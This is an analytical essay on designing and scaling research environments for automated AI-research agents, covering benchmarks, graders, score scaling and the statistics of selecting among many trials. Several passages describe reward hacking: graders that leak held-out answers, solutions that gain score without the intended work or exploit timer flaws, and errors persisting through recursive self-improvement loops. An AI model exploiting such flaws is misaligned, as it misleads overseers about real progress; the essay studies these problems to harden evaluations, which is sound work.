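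If a task comes from a published paper, the agent may already know the answer. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers that probably came out after the models' training data ended, limited web search to material from before October 2024, and blocked 160 web addresses. Newer models will have been trained on these papers, so the precautions will stop working. Experts can instead write questions with no published answer, but this takes a lot of skilled labour. According to *RSI-Bench*, which seems to be an earlier release of the benchmark RSI-Exam, each task needs a domain expert to propose it and run the baselines, a developer to implement it, and two rounds of review.

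A task must also leave room for progress after the first good idea. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, turned papers from 18 fields into environments and had experts with doctorates rate 90 of these environments. On a five-point scale, the experts gave 4.81 for room to improve on the starting solution but only 3.09 for whether the task would require more than a single idea. They also criticised simplifications made to fit the computing budget. Simplifying a problem so that it runs quickly can remove the part that required research.

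A task can give the agent no starting solution, a weak one or a strong one. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides none. The agent gets a base model and internet access but no training code or data, so it has to build the whole pipeline and can fail for reasons unrelated to research ideas. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model that wouldn't load for testing until the agent noticed a missing configuration file.

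A weak starting solution avoids this problem and leaves plenty of room for improvement. *Environments for Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which presents RSI-Exam, describes a chip-design task in which the agent chooses a version of each logic gate so that signals arrive on time with little wasted power. The supplied solver picks the strongest version everywhere, and the agent is allowed to delete all of it. But a large gain may only mean that the agent remembered the standard method.

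An improvement means more when the starting code is strong, but the agent may also copy the approach in that code. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones. Every run used the same basic method under a different name, and they suspect that agents often follow the methods they see in the starting code.

The startup Recursive tried both kinds of starting point on autoresearch. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports 0.9109 bits per byte from Karpathy's already tuned code and 0.9344 from a plain, untuned model that began at 1.059. Even the run from the untuned model finished slightly ahead of the 0.9372 reached by autoresearch@home, a public effort by several dozen people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive concedes that the underlying models may have known many of the public techniques,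 so the results don't show that the system rediscovered them.

### What the agent may change, and for how long

The changes a task permits affect what it rewards, as two versions of the NanoGPT speedrun show. In the original, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss in the shortest time, and they may change almost anything except the data. A newer version lets them change only the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, and its settings. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, considers the newer version more like research because it rewards finding the best method instead of the fastest program.

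The narrow version also makes it clearer why a score improved. Recursive's best autoresearch solution combined changes to the architecture, memory, loss functions, optimiser and compiler settings, and finding out how much each contributed would take many more runs. The case for broad permissions is that real gains often come from several parts working together. In RSI-Exam, the builder fixes only the form of the answer. The chip task specifies one function signature and one output format, and the submission must be an algorithm, not a list of precomputed answers. RSI-Bench sorts its tasks by whether the agent submits a method, a set of model weights or a harness, so an agent can practise on the kinds of component it would change to improve itself.

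Cai and colleagues limit the number of rounds, so listing a directory counts as much as launching a long training run. Most builders of larger tasks limit hours or money instead, which makes planning part of the task. In the run with the missing file, Opus 4.5 first tried to train on 203,178 examples, but the command timed out after nearly six hours with training 38% complete. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished with a model that solved 37.3% of the programming problems, up from zero. But a limit in hours makes the result depend on the hardware. Recursive searched on H100 chips and had to move its solution to a newer B200 for a fair comparison with the public results.

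The right length for the budget is less clear. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave a GPT-5 agent 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. Progress usually levelled off after about nine hours, and resuming the best runs with another 12 hours and $10 didn't improve them. Wang and colleagues allowed an hour per session, and almost every session ended because the agent stopped on its own. These results favour short budgets, but they may not hold for agents that are better at using feedback. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* points out that an agent that starts behind can overtake one that improves more slowly, which a short test would miss.

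Long time budgets are expensive. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models on the optimiser speedrun, some lasting eight days, each with eight H200 GPUs. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's internal test uses an ordinary processor, and OpenAI uses one H100 for less than a day. PostTrainBench is smaller in scale, and running Claude Opus 4.6 on all 28 of its combinations of model and test cost $600 to $750 in model fees, plus up to about $840 in GPU rental.

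### What the agent sees and what the grader measures

When an environment has a separate held-out set, as most larger ones do, the builder has to decide how much that set should differ from the development set. A random split shows whether the agent merely fitted the examples it could see. Wang and colleagues also require the held-out cases to differ from the development cases in some documented condition, such as the settings of a simulation. People want research to produce methods that work elsewhere, and this requirement comes closer to testing for that. It can also penalise a good method for conditions the agent had no way to anticipate.

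The builder must also decide how much feedback to give the agent. In the RSI-Exam chip task, the agent can run the real scoring code on its visible designs as often as it likes, but it never gets a score on the hidden designs while it works. At the end, a fresh offline machine runs the final method once to produce the score. Hiding the score prevents the agent from tuning to the hidden designs, but the agent then has to judge for itself whether a gain on the visible designs will carry over to them.

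The main choice in designing the grader is between a script and a judge. A script gives the same submission the same score every time and takes little enough compute to run on thousands of attempts, but it requires a single ranking of solutions. Wang and colleagues accept a task with a second quantity, such as memory use, only if that quantity can become a fixed limit. Otherwise someone has to choose the weights that determine which solution wins. The builder of the chip task did this by adding wasted power to weighted penalties for late signals.

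Model judges can grade work that has no such formula. PostTrainBench uses GPT-5-mini to grade creative writing and health advice. Garikaparthi and colleagues avoid model judges because they can overrate superficial novelty and because their verdicts correlate poorly with whether an idea works when someone runs it. This objection seems right for research ideas that a program can test, but it is weaker for writing, where the score is supposed to capture someone's judgement of the text. Either kind of grader can reward cheating, so a high score needs further checks.

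### Turning raw scores into comparable ones

An error in a weather estimate and an accuracy on a programming test have different units, so builders rescale them. Let $v$ be the raw score, $w$ the score of the starting solution and $u$ a target score, all on the same held-out set. Wang and colleagues use

$$b(v) = \frac{v - w}{u - w}$$

so the starting solution gets 0 and the target gets 1. The formula also works when lower is better, because both differences then change sign.

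In one environment, the agent estimates the state of a simulated weather system from noisy observations of half its components. The starting solution runs a small set (an ensemble) of forecasts and infers the unobserved components from how they vary with the observed ones across the forecasts. With so few forecasts, some of these correlations arise by chance, which leaves room for a better method. The agent can test its changes on 160 development cases, and the grader uses 324 held-out cases from different simulation conditions.

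The starting solution has an average error of 1.786, the source paper's method 1.390, and the target is 1.156. The paper's method therefore scores

$$\frac{1.390 - 1.786}{1.156 - 1.786} = \frac{-0.396}{-0.630} \approx 0.63$$

An agent that reduced the error to 1.30 would score 0.77 and beat the paper's result. One that raised it to 1.90 would score −0.18.

The target may be unreachable. Wang and colleagues set it from a theoretical bound or an idealised solution, which may use information the agent doesn't have. So a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the agent found 80% of the possible improvement. The reference baseline is easier to interpret if it was produced under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues had a separate agent reimplement each paper's method within the task's limits instead of copying the published number. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) compares agents with published results,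 human results and other frontier models.

An agent's score can look very different depending on which result counts as zero. Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by the withheld method's score. On the task about learning new categories, the agent's best accuracy was 80.42%, compared with 86.75% for the strongest supplied method (the baseline) and 88.01% for the withheld method. The ratio is 0.91, which seems close to success. On a scale where the baseline is 0 and the withheld method is 1, the same result is about −5. Garikaparthi and colleagues acknowledge that many of their results with ratios above 0.9 are below the baseline, and they separately report how often the agent beat it.

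PostTrainBench has a similar ambiguity. In its first results, Opus 4.6 averaged 23.2%, while the official instruction-tuned models averaged 51.1%. The base models averaged 7.5%, or 18.1% with a few worked examples in the prompt. Opus 4.6 therefore closed 36% of the gap between the base and official models if the baseline is 7.5%, but only 15% if it is 18.1%.

RSI-Bench fixes four points on its scale: 0 for the weak baseline, 0.3 for a reference solution, 0.6 for the state of the art and 1.0 for an upper bound. A score above 0.6 therefore means on every task that the agent beat the state of the art. If only two points were fixed, the state of the art could score 0.1 on one task and 0.9 on another, and it would be hard to tell from an average how often an agent beat it. However, equal steps on the four-point scale can represent very unequal improvements.

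### What different hand-built environments isolate

The three best-known early environments each cover a different part of research. MLE-bench uses contests from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven research engineering problems that human experts also attempted. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate a published paper, and graders follow a rubric that the benchmark's builders developed with the paper's authors. The times for these three and for ResearchGym come from a comparison by Garikaparthi and colleagues.

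| Environment | What the agent starts with | What it mainly tests | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | A contest's data and rules | Building a good predictive model | 24 hours |
| RE-Bench | Working code for a hard engineering problem | Research engineering, compared with experts | 8–32 hours |
| PaperBench | A published paper | Reproducing a known result | 12 hours |
| ResearchGym | A paper's code without its new method | Finding a new method and making it work | 12–24 hours |
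| PostTrainBench | A base model and no code | Building a training pipeline | 10 hours |
| RSI-Exam | A weak but working method | Repeated improvement that carries over to hidden data | Varies |

MLE-bench now looks like a poor guide to research ability. Models have probably seen solutions to its older contests in training, and ML-Master, an agent that led the benchmark, did badly when Garikaparthi and colleagues ran it on ResearchGym. The design of RE-Bench has held up better. It uses a reference solution only to scale the score and never shows it to the agent, and *RSI-Atlas* calls RE-Bench the closest precedent for its own hidden papers. But RE-Bench can need 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 12 for ResearchGym.

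Reimplementing papers, the skill that PaperBench tests, has become one step in building other environments. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 do this, and 189 of the 198 environments that reached this stage passed, some after repairs. The pass mark was lower than PaperBench's because the reimplementation only had to beat the starting solution.

On ResearchGym, the GPT-5 agent beat the supplied methods in one run out of 15. In that run, where the task was to explain predictions about time series, it also beat the withheld method by a wide margin, 0.589 against 0.463. To find out whether the agent lacked ideas or the skill to carry them out, Garikaparthi and colleagues told it the main idea of each withheld method, but it still fell short. On a reinforcement-learning task, it described the method correctly, but the component meant to generate extra training data never produced any. They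 conclude that execution was the larger obstacle.

This is nearly the reverse of what Lim and colleagues found on PostTrainBench, where agents executed well but rarely changed strategy. The models may explain part of the difference, since GPT-5 is older than the Opus 4.6 that Lim and colleagues used for their interventions. The tasks also differ. There are well-known recipes for post-training a small model, whereas the ResearchGym methods required agents to get unfamiliar code working inside someone else's repository.

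Scores on PostTrainBench have risen since its release. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex averaged 36.5% with one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, compared with 44.8% for the official version. The agent's version did better on function calling, where a model must turn a request into a correct command (93.5% against 84%), but much worse on creative writing (13.6% against 49.2%). Rank and colleagues caution that developers train official models for many uses at once, while the agent trains for a single test. The function-calling result therefore shows skill at a narrow target, but doesn't show that the agent could produce a better general model.

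On RSI-Exam, Opus 5 has the highest mean score over 88 tasks, at 0.464, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.433 and GLM 5.3 at 0.403. If the scale still has the four points that RSI-Bench describes, Opus 5's mean falls between the reference solution and the state of the art. Most of the models ran in different harnesses, so the ranking compares combinations of model and harness. Wang and colleagues built tasks automatically and had AI judges compare them with RSI-Exam's expert-written tasks. The judges rated RSI-Exam higher on resistance to saturation, but lower on telling good solutions apart and on resisting shortcuts.

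### Which problems make good first tasks

Recursive chose its first three public tasks for their practical importance and fast feedback. It also says they suit automated research because they have clear metrics, relatively low variance, and graders that it can harden against reward hacking. A clear metric lets a system keep or discard a change without asking anyone, and low variance lets it recognise a small gain after a few runs. Hardening the grader matters even for a task as simple as autoresearch, where Recursive had to remove minor reward hacks from the best public solution before comparing it with its own.

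Besides autoresearch, Recursive ran the NanoGPT speedrun and SOL-ExecBench, a set of 235 GPU kernels (small programs that do basic calculations on the chip). It cut the speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. Amazon correctly describes this as beating a two-year human leaderboard record, but the margin is under 3%. On SOL-ExecBench, where 1.0 is an estimate of the hardware's limit, the average rose from 0.699 to 0.754, closing 18% of the remaining gap to that limit. These are useful improvements to real parts of AI development, on problems where people had already decided what counts as better.

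Criteria like these exclude a lot of research. Wang and colleagues screened 10,800 recent papers for a numerical objective, a measured baseline, a metric that a deterministic script can compute, an affordable method, room for improvement and a suitable licence. About 20% passed (2,117 papers). Some papers failed for reasons unrelated to the kind of research, such as the licence, but the criteria also leave no obvious place for a paper that explains why a method works or shows that a popular measure is misleading. Nor is there an obvious place for a result that takes months to confirm, because an agent that learns from its scores needs many scores.

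Some builders are trying to relax these limits. In one setting of *RSI-Env* (2026), the agent gets an open-ended goal and no benchmark feedback, while a separate controller keeps the evaluation data private. The agent must decide what to improve and how to tell whether it succeeded. In *EvalResearchBench* (2026), the task is to choose the measure itself. An agent has a limited budget to design an evaluator whose scores match those of established benchmarks, including some it cannot see. The best result was about 75% agreement, and the ceiling was 91% because the benchmarks disagree with each other. Agents can therefore help decide how to measure progress, but people still chose the benchmarks that the evaluator had to match.

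## Producing research environments in large numbers

Experts have written enough research environments to test an agent, but far too few to train one. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, count 7 tasks in RE-Bench, 13 each in MLGym-Bench and MLAgentBench, 20 in AIRS-Bench and 75 in MLE-bench. An agent trained on all 128 could raise its scores by learning the quirks of their datasets and graders, without getting better at research. This is less of a problem for mathematics and coding models, because developers can train them on large collections of problems and public code. It is also hard to adjust the difficulty of a hand-built research task, so the task stops being useful once agents solve it every time.

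Most of the evidence on how many environments an agent needs comes from agents that use tools such as databases and web search. In *Agent-World* (2026), raising the number of training environments from 0 to about 2,000 lifted the average score from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500. The quality and variety of environments matter too. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports better results from 85 verified environments than other methods got from much larger sets. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds did better on mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. Research tasks are longer and more varied, so these numbers may not carry over exactly, but a hundred or so environments is probably not enough.

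### From a topic to a working task

ML-AutoResearch, the pipeline that Cai and colleagues built, has GPT-5 do nearly all the work that an expert would otherwise do:

1. GPT-5 lists research topics in batches of 20, such as detecting anomalies in tables. Each prompt includes the earlier topics as ones to avoid.
2. For each topic, GPT-5 proposes a task, a metric and the name of a dataset. The program searches Hugging Face, a site that hosts public datasets, and drops the topic if nothing there is a close enough match. Otherwise it shows GPT-5 a few real rows, so that the code will fit the actual columns. Topics that need no data, such as simple games, skip this step.
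3. GPT-5 writes the configuration, the starting code and the grader. Its instructions are to keep the starting solution simple and "leave room for the agent to improve it".
4. GPT-5 attempts the task as an agent would. If the attempt ends without an error and returns a finite score, the program accepts the task.

When the trial run fails, the program gives GPT-5 the error log with probability $p_{\text{debug}}$ and asks for corrected code. Otherwise it asks for new code without the log. Always repairing tends to preserve a bad design, while restarting every time discards code that was almost right. Cai and colleagues got noticeably more working tasks with values of $p_{\text{debug}}$ between 0 and 1 than at either extreme. The program discards the task after a fixed number of failures.

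Of 1,000 topics, 914 had suitable data (or needed none), and 555 of those became working environments. No human reviewed them, so the number can grow with the computing budget.

The trial run shows that a task works mechanically, but not that its score is meaningful. The task that Cai and colleagues print as a random example has a serious flaw, because its starting code is so weak that almost any real attempt would beat it. The task uses HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one paragraph. The agent must answer each question and identify the sentences that support the answer. The starting code answers "yes" to questions that begin with words like "is" or "did" and gives a paragraph title for all others. It scores 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1.

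The grader then marks submissions against HotpotQA's public validation set. The starting code loads the same set with its correct answers, so an agent could copy them into its submission and get a perfect score. The expected training time in the task description is three to five hours, although the prompt specified a task that runs in under 30 minutes. One example is not enough to tell how common such flaws are, but a check for errors and finite scores would catch neither of them.

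### Why a spread of difficulty matters

Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 attempt each of the 555 tasks up to 256 times.

| Result of GPT-5's attempts | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always improved on the starting solution | 175 | 31.5% |
| Sometimes improved on it | 185 | 33.3% |
| Valid solutions, but never an improvement | 123 | 22.2% |
| No valid solution | 72 | 13.0% |

They take this as evidence that the tasks reach the limits of GPT-5's ability. That is probably right for many of them, but the bottom row is a bit odd because every task had already passed a trial run in which GPT-5 got a finite score. Repeated failure to produce a valid solution may therefore mean that some of the 72 tasks are faulty or unreliable rather than hard.

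A set of tasks needs a range of difficulty because of how reinforcement learning works. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model attempts the same task several times, and training compares the attempts with each other. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, give the formula for how strongly training favours attempt $i$:

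$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for that attempt, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes behaviour in above-average attempts more likely and behaviour in below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, none is above or below average, so the model learns nothing from the group.

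Suppose the reward is 1 for beating the starting solution and 0 otherwise, and the model makes a group of eight attempts at each task. If it succeeds half the time, all eight attempts get the same reward in fewer than 1% of groups. If it succeeds 2% of the time, all eight fail in about 85% of groups, and the computing power used on them is wasted. With this reward, the 185 tasks where GPT-5 sometimes beat the starting solution are the most useful for a model of similar ability. A reward based on the size of the improvement would also give a training signal on many of the 175 easier tasks.

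Which tasks are useful depends on how capable the model is. A weaker model needs easier tasks to get any successes, and a model that improves will move on to tasks it used to fail. Cai and colleagues used the attempts for supervised fine-tuning, which has a simpler requirement. If they keep only trajectories that beat the starting solution, GPT-5 must succeed at a task at least once for that task to provide anything to imitate.

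Partial credit makes more of the hard tasks usable. Zhou and colleagues at Meta have the agents that build a task also implement several increasingly sophisticated methods and record each method's score as a milestone. An attempt that reaches only the lowest milestone then gets a higher reward than one that reaches none, even if both are far from a good solution.

### From a paper to a task

In ML-AutoResearch, a language model chooses which problems to pose, whereas Wang and colleagues take problems from published papers. Their pipeline, RSI-Forge, divides the work of building environments among three agents. In the main run, all three were Claude Opus 5 in separate sessions.

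The author agent reads the paper and adapts its problem into a task. It writes the instructions, the starting solution, the code that generates data, and the grader, and it measures the scores of the starting solution and the target. It also implements the paper's method for use in preliminary checks. The reviewer agent then judges whether someone could understand the task from the supplied materials and whether the grader measures the stated objective. Scripted tests check that scores differ more between solutions than between grading runs of the same solution.

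Next, the reproducer agent implements the paper's method from scratch. It gets the paper and everything a later agent will get, including the instructions, the development data and the development grader. It doesn't get the author's implementation, the record of how the author built the task, the test data or the target score.

The reproducer can't copy the author's code, so its success is evidence that the instructions are complete. A method might depend on a detail that the author forgot to write down, and an independent attempt is likely to expose the omission. Hiding the test data and the target prevents the reproducer from tuning its implementation to them, which would make the reference baseline unfairly hard to beat. The reproduction has to outperform the starting solution, so each accepted task comes with direct evidence that improvement is possible. The agents that later attempt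 the task don't get the paper, since they could simply implement its method.

Wang and colleagues screened 10,800 papers, of which 2,117 passed. They began building environments from 213 of these and stopped when they had 180 accepted environments. Fourteen attempts failed at the design stage, one during the build, nine at reproduction and nine in a final test that starts the environment and grades a submission. The 85% success rate is higher than ML-AutoResearch's 61% on topics with data, despite stricter checks, but Wang and colleagues attempted only a tenth of the eligible papers.

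Repairs account for much of that success. At least one check failed for 79% of the accepted environments, and the author agent had up to three attempts per stage to fix the problem. A model read the records of these repairs and classified the defects, often finding several in the same repair:

- In 66% of repairs, a check could not detect the failure it was meant to detect.
- In 63%, the instructions were wrong or incomplete.
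- In 54%, a check inspected a different copy of the code from the one that mattered.
- In 37%, a solution could gain score without doing the intended work.

Most of these defects don't cause a crash. An environment with a useless check or an easy way to gain score can still run and return a finite number, which is all that ML-AutoResearch requires. Its 555 environments probably contain many similar defects that nobody has found.

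Building each accepted environment took a median of 170 million tokens, of which the author agent typically used 82%, the reviewer 14% and the reproducer 3%. The cost is lower than that total suggests because 99.6% of the input tokens were cache reads, which are cheaper because the model reuses text it has already processed. Wang and colleagues also built 30 environments with GPT-5.6 Sol instead of Opus 5, bringing the number of environments to 210.

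### Where experts and AI judges disagreed

A panel of three AI judges also rated the 90 environments that human experts had rated, using the same scale from 1 to 5, where higher is better. Only one expert rated each environment.

| Quality of the environment | Experts | AI judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single idea does not exhaust the task | 3.09 | 3.98 | +0.89 |
| The grader resists shortcuts | 4.09 | 4.67 | +0.58 |
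| The task is faithful to the paper | 3.72 | 4.22 | +0.50 |
| The metric measures the right thing | 4.40 | 4.49 | +0.09 |
| The score separates good solutions from bad | 4.74 | 4.65 | −0.09 |
| Average over all nine qualities | 4.24 | 4.54 | +0.30 |

Part of the largest difference is explained by the experts' access to evidence the judges lacked, namely how well agents had done on a task over several sessions. One expert gave the lowest possible rating for resistance to exhaustion after a search method supplied with the task covered about 69% of the scoring range in five minutes on an ordinary processor. The expert also noted that agents had reached the target score in their first session. Wang and colleagues point out that reaching the target doesn't prove that no further gains exist. It is still a bad sign for an environment meant to reward repeated improvement.

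The experts were sometimes wrong about shortcuts. One proposed an attack that relied on repeated feedback from the held-out test, which the environment doesn't provide. Another found a real defect in an environment that had passed every automated check and the reviewer agent's review. The task supplied the definitions of the held-out problem families, so a solution could recognise which family it was facing and look up the parameters it was supposed to estimate.

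One complaint about fidelity concerned a task based on a paper that matched recordings of brain activity to 50 categories of things people had seen or heard about. The task kept the categories but replaced the recordings with artificial numbers from a simple linear model of the brain. The expert gave it 2 for fidelity, while the judges averaged 4.5. Both ratings are understandable, because the simplification kept the broad question but removed most of what made it difficult.

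The judges' generosity does not appear to come from Opus 5 favouring the environments it built. Opus 5 gave its own environments an average of 4.37 and those built by GPT-5.6 Sol 4.25, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same two sets 4.40 and 4.27. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most generous judge. Without it, the panel's average on the 90 environments falls to 4.39, but the remaining judges are still more lenient than the experts about exhaustion and shortcuts. The larger problem seems to be that the models miss things a specialist notices.

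### Breadth, and how much of it is machine learning

RSI-Forge covers 18 fields, which would be very hard to achieve by hiring experts to write every task. Of the 180 environments in the main run, robotics has the most, with 14, and machine learning has the fewest, with 6. Estimating weather or choosing footholds for a robot could teach an agent useful habits, such as checking whether a gain is larger than the noise. But a system meant to improve its successor has to know how to train models, and six tasks offer little practice at that.

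Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, apply a similar approach to AI papers alone and have released 1,000 environments, which they call Scientist World. They started with 124,816 papers and used a language model to remove weak papers and those that don't propose a method. They then ranked the rest by

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{q}{10}\left(1 - \frac{r}{10}\right)}$$

where $q$ is the model's rating of the paper's quality and $r$ its rating of how difficult the paper would be to reproduce, both out of 10. An excellent paper that needs a great deal of computing power ($q = 9$, $r = 8$) gets 0.42, while a decent paper with cheap experiments ($q = 7$, $r = 3$) gets 0.70. The ranking therefore favours problems that an agent can study cheaply, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most for building better models.

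Goldie and colleagues get their variety by recombining parts. Their generator, DiscoGen, divides each area of machine learning into modules, such as the loss function, the optimiser and the network architecture. A task specifies which modules the agent must write, which datasets it may use while working, and which datasets the grader will use afterwards. For an area with $m$ modules, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the underlying code, the number of tasks is

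$$N = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot b \cdot (2^m - 1)\,(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

The 2 stands for the choice between starting with empty modules or working ones, and the 3 for the choice of scoring performance, energy use or speed. The next factor counts the ways to choose at least one module for the agent to write. The last counts the ways to assign each dataset to development, testing or neither, with at least one dataset for development and one for testing.

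With one version of the code, four modules and five datasets give 16,200 tasks, and the whole generator supports billions. An agent that has learned to write good loss functions for image classifiers will find thousands of these tasks nearly identical, so there are fewer distinct research problems than tasks. Still, Goldie and colleagues found that tuning an agent's prompt on a larger number of randomly generated tasks produced better prompts, even for areas of machine learning left out of the tuning.

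### The cost in depth

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task, so anyone using it to train agents has a strong reason to keep each run short. Zhou and colleagues went furthest in shortening runs, by having agents invent new tasks with only 50 to 200 examples each. Running an agent's code took almost 200 seconds on average on standard machine-learning tasks, mostly because the datasets were large, and under 15 seconds on the new tasks.

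In one of these tasks, the agent must judge the severity of road damage from synthetic images. The correct label follows from a formula that another agent chose, based on the share of edge pixels plus some added blur. The task gives the agent quick practice at writing and debugging a complete pipeline, but it can't teach what happens when a method is applied to a large, messy dataset. An agent may also learn to look for the kind of simple rule that a language model would invent.

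Lu and colleagues try to limit this loss with rules for shrinking experiments. A builder may use a smaller model, less data or fewer training steps, but must keep the procedure, so if the original experiment trained a model from scratch, the task must too. One task keeps its source paper's question, whether a Transformer can train without its usual normalisation layers, but uses a reduced version of the ImageNet image collection. The builder must also check that a basic method doesn't already solve the smaller version. The rules also forbid agents from succeeding by changing the problem, so an agent that has to improve a Mamba model, an alternative to the Transformer, may not replace it with a Transformer.

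Even so, the resulting tasks are small. Builders could use up to 70 GPU-hours on a paper, but the median was 0.4. On ten of the less demanding environments, agents beat the paper's reproduced method in 84% of attempts when they started from it and in 74% when they started with only the problem. Lu and colleagues describe this as surpassing the human researchers. A more cautious reading is that the agents beat a scaled-down copy of the researchers' method. A builder may have used far less compute on that copy than the 30 GPU-hours available to each attempt.

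*Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper about agents that operate computers, argues that shallow environments add little however many trajectories they produce. Its pipeline built only six environments, including an email service and a calendar, but filled them with realistic and consistent data. The right balance between number and depth is still unknown for research agents. A sensible compromise might be to use many small tasks to teach debugging and experimental habits, and a few large ones to teach an agent when a result from a small experiment will hold at scale.

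### Mistakes that builders and agents share

Language models can also pass on their own errors. In ML-AutoResearch, GPT-5 proposes the topics, writes the graders, tests the tasks and supplies most of the trajectories that smaller models imitate. If GPT-5 is wrong about how to evaluate some kind of method, it may write a grader that rewards the wrong thing, satisfy that grader in the trial run, and produce high-scoring trajectories that train the next model to make the same mistake. The collection also leaves out tasks that GPT-5 can't get to run, so it will tend to underrepresent the kinds of work that GPT-5 is worst at. In a recursive loop, where each model builds environments for its successor, such errors could persist for generations without lowering any score.

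Separating the roles of author, reviewer and reproducer helps only partly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate sessions don't make the errors independent when all three roles use the same model. Some finished environments still left grading material where an agent could reach it. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced Opus 5, the AI judges rated the resulting environments about the same, which shows that the procedure doesn't depend on one model, though the two models may still make the same mistakes.

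Lu and colleagues build each environment with a rotation of models from the GPT, Claude, MiniMax and GLM families. Each paper goes through nine rounds: three to reproduce the result, three to design the task, one to package it and two to verify the work. Each builder audits the previous one's claims and can send the work back, which happened at least once for 37% of the environments. This is good evidence that later builders catch errors, although another session with the same model might also have caught some of them.

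The standards that builders enforce also matter. In Scientist World, the automatic check on a reproduced result allows a gap of up to 0.3 on a metric that runs from 0 to 1, provided the two values differ by less than a factor of two, so a reproduced accuracy of 0.60 would pass against a published 0.85. A verifier agent also approved every released environment, but an agent's review can miss serious defects. In RSI-Forge, a reviewer agent approved an environment that gave away its held-out definitions. Wang and colleagues recommend targeted expert review as production grows. Reviewing a sample takes much less expert time than writing every task, and it lets builders estimate how many defects their own checks miss.

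## Checking that a higher score is a real improvement

Even a sound environment can give a misleading score. An agent that tries many versions and keeps the best will sometimes keep one that was only lucky. It may also find a way to raise the score without doing the intended work, which is called reward hacking. Both are more likely with more attempts, so the risk is higher in an overnight run of a hundred experiments than when a person tries three ideas in a week. Rerunning a solution will usually show whether it was lucky, but it won't catch one that exploits a flaw in the timer, because that solution will look just as fast every time.

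### Why the best of many trials looks better than it is

Suppose an agent writes 100 versions of a training script, none of them any better than the original. Each measured score differs from the true score by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If $\mu$ is the true score that all the versions share and $\sigma$ is the noise, the highest of $n$ measured scores is on average

$$E[\max(s_1, \dots, s_n)] = \mu + c_n\,\sigma$$

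where $c_n$ is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The best of the 100 versions will therefore appear about 0.025 better than the original, even though nothing has improved.

In practice, the versions' true scores also vary. If the standard deviation of the true scores is 0.005, the version with the highest measured score will appear about 0.028 better than average, but its true advantage will be only about a fifth of that, or 0.0056. The agent is right to pick this version, since it has no better information, but it would be wrong to report a gain of 0.028.

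In a loop that builds on each accepted change, a lucky score can also block later progress. If the current version's recorded score is 0.025 too high, a new version that is truly 0.01 better can replace it only if its own score is too high by at least 0.015, which happens about 7% of the time. The loop will reject most real improvements of this size and may appear unable to find any more. Measuring the current version again before each comparison avoids this, but requires an extra run.

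A rewritten research agent's score is noisy because the agent's search goes differently on each run, and the score of any solution it finds can be noisy too. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single wrongly accepted rewrite can derail later rounds, because they build on it. To guard against lucky scores, the final agent from their main run penalises each candidate by its distance from the median of the top candidates. But the penalty doesn't change the order of the candidates. For example, if the median is 0.70 and the penalty is half the distance, scores of 0.72 and 0.76 become 0.71 and 0.73. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on held-out runs and found that it never changed which candidate the agent selected.

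### What it costs to rule out luck

The simplest remedy is to repeat the runs. Averaging $n$ runs divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. If the noise is 0.01 per run, each version needs about eight runs for a difference of 0.01 to be twice its uncertainty, which is a common standard of evidence. If each run takes a day on one GPU, the comparison takes 16 GPU-days. A difference half as large would require four times as many runs.

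Running every version once and repeating only the most promising saves compute. For 100 versions, one run each plus eight more each for the original and the top five takes 148 runs, while repeating everything would take more than 800. Only the new runs should count in the final comparison, because the top five got there partly through luck in their first run.

Fresh held-out data is needed to detect a version that happens to suit the particular test examples, because repeated runs on the same examples won't reveal it. A held-out set becomes less fresh each time its score influences what the agent keeps. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes a task where this effect is easy to calculate, because the labels are random coin flips. The smallest version has 20 public test rows. If an agent made 100 sets of random guesses, the best set would get about 77% of those rows right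 but still get 50% on new data. In the largest version, which has 20,000 public rows, the best set would get only about 51% right. Larger test sets help, but they take longer to grade and may be expensive to collect.

The agent can also require a minimum gain before it accepts a change. To keep the chance of accepting any of 100 worthless versions below 5%, the threshold in this example would have to be about 0.033. A version with a real gain of 0.02 would then pass only one time in ten. Many useful improvements in machine learning are small, so a threshold this strict would reject many of them. A strict threshold probably makes more sense for an agent that rewrites itself, where a mistake affects every later round, than for an overnight search that a person will review in the morning.

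### Four models on 120 research environments

Wang and colleagues tested how well agents make these judgements, using environments they had built from published papers. They chose 120 of these at random before looking at any scores. Four models, all running in Claude Code, worked on each environment for three successive sessions. Every session began with an empty context, but the agent inherited its previous solution, saved versions, experiment log and notes. The models' weights stayed the same, and the agents didn't get held-out scores while they worked.

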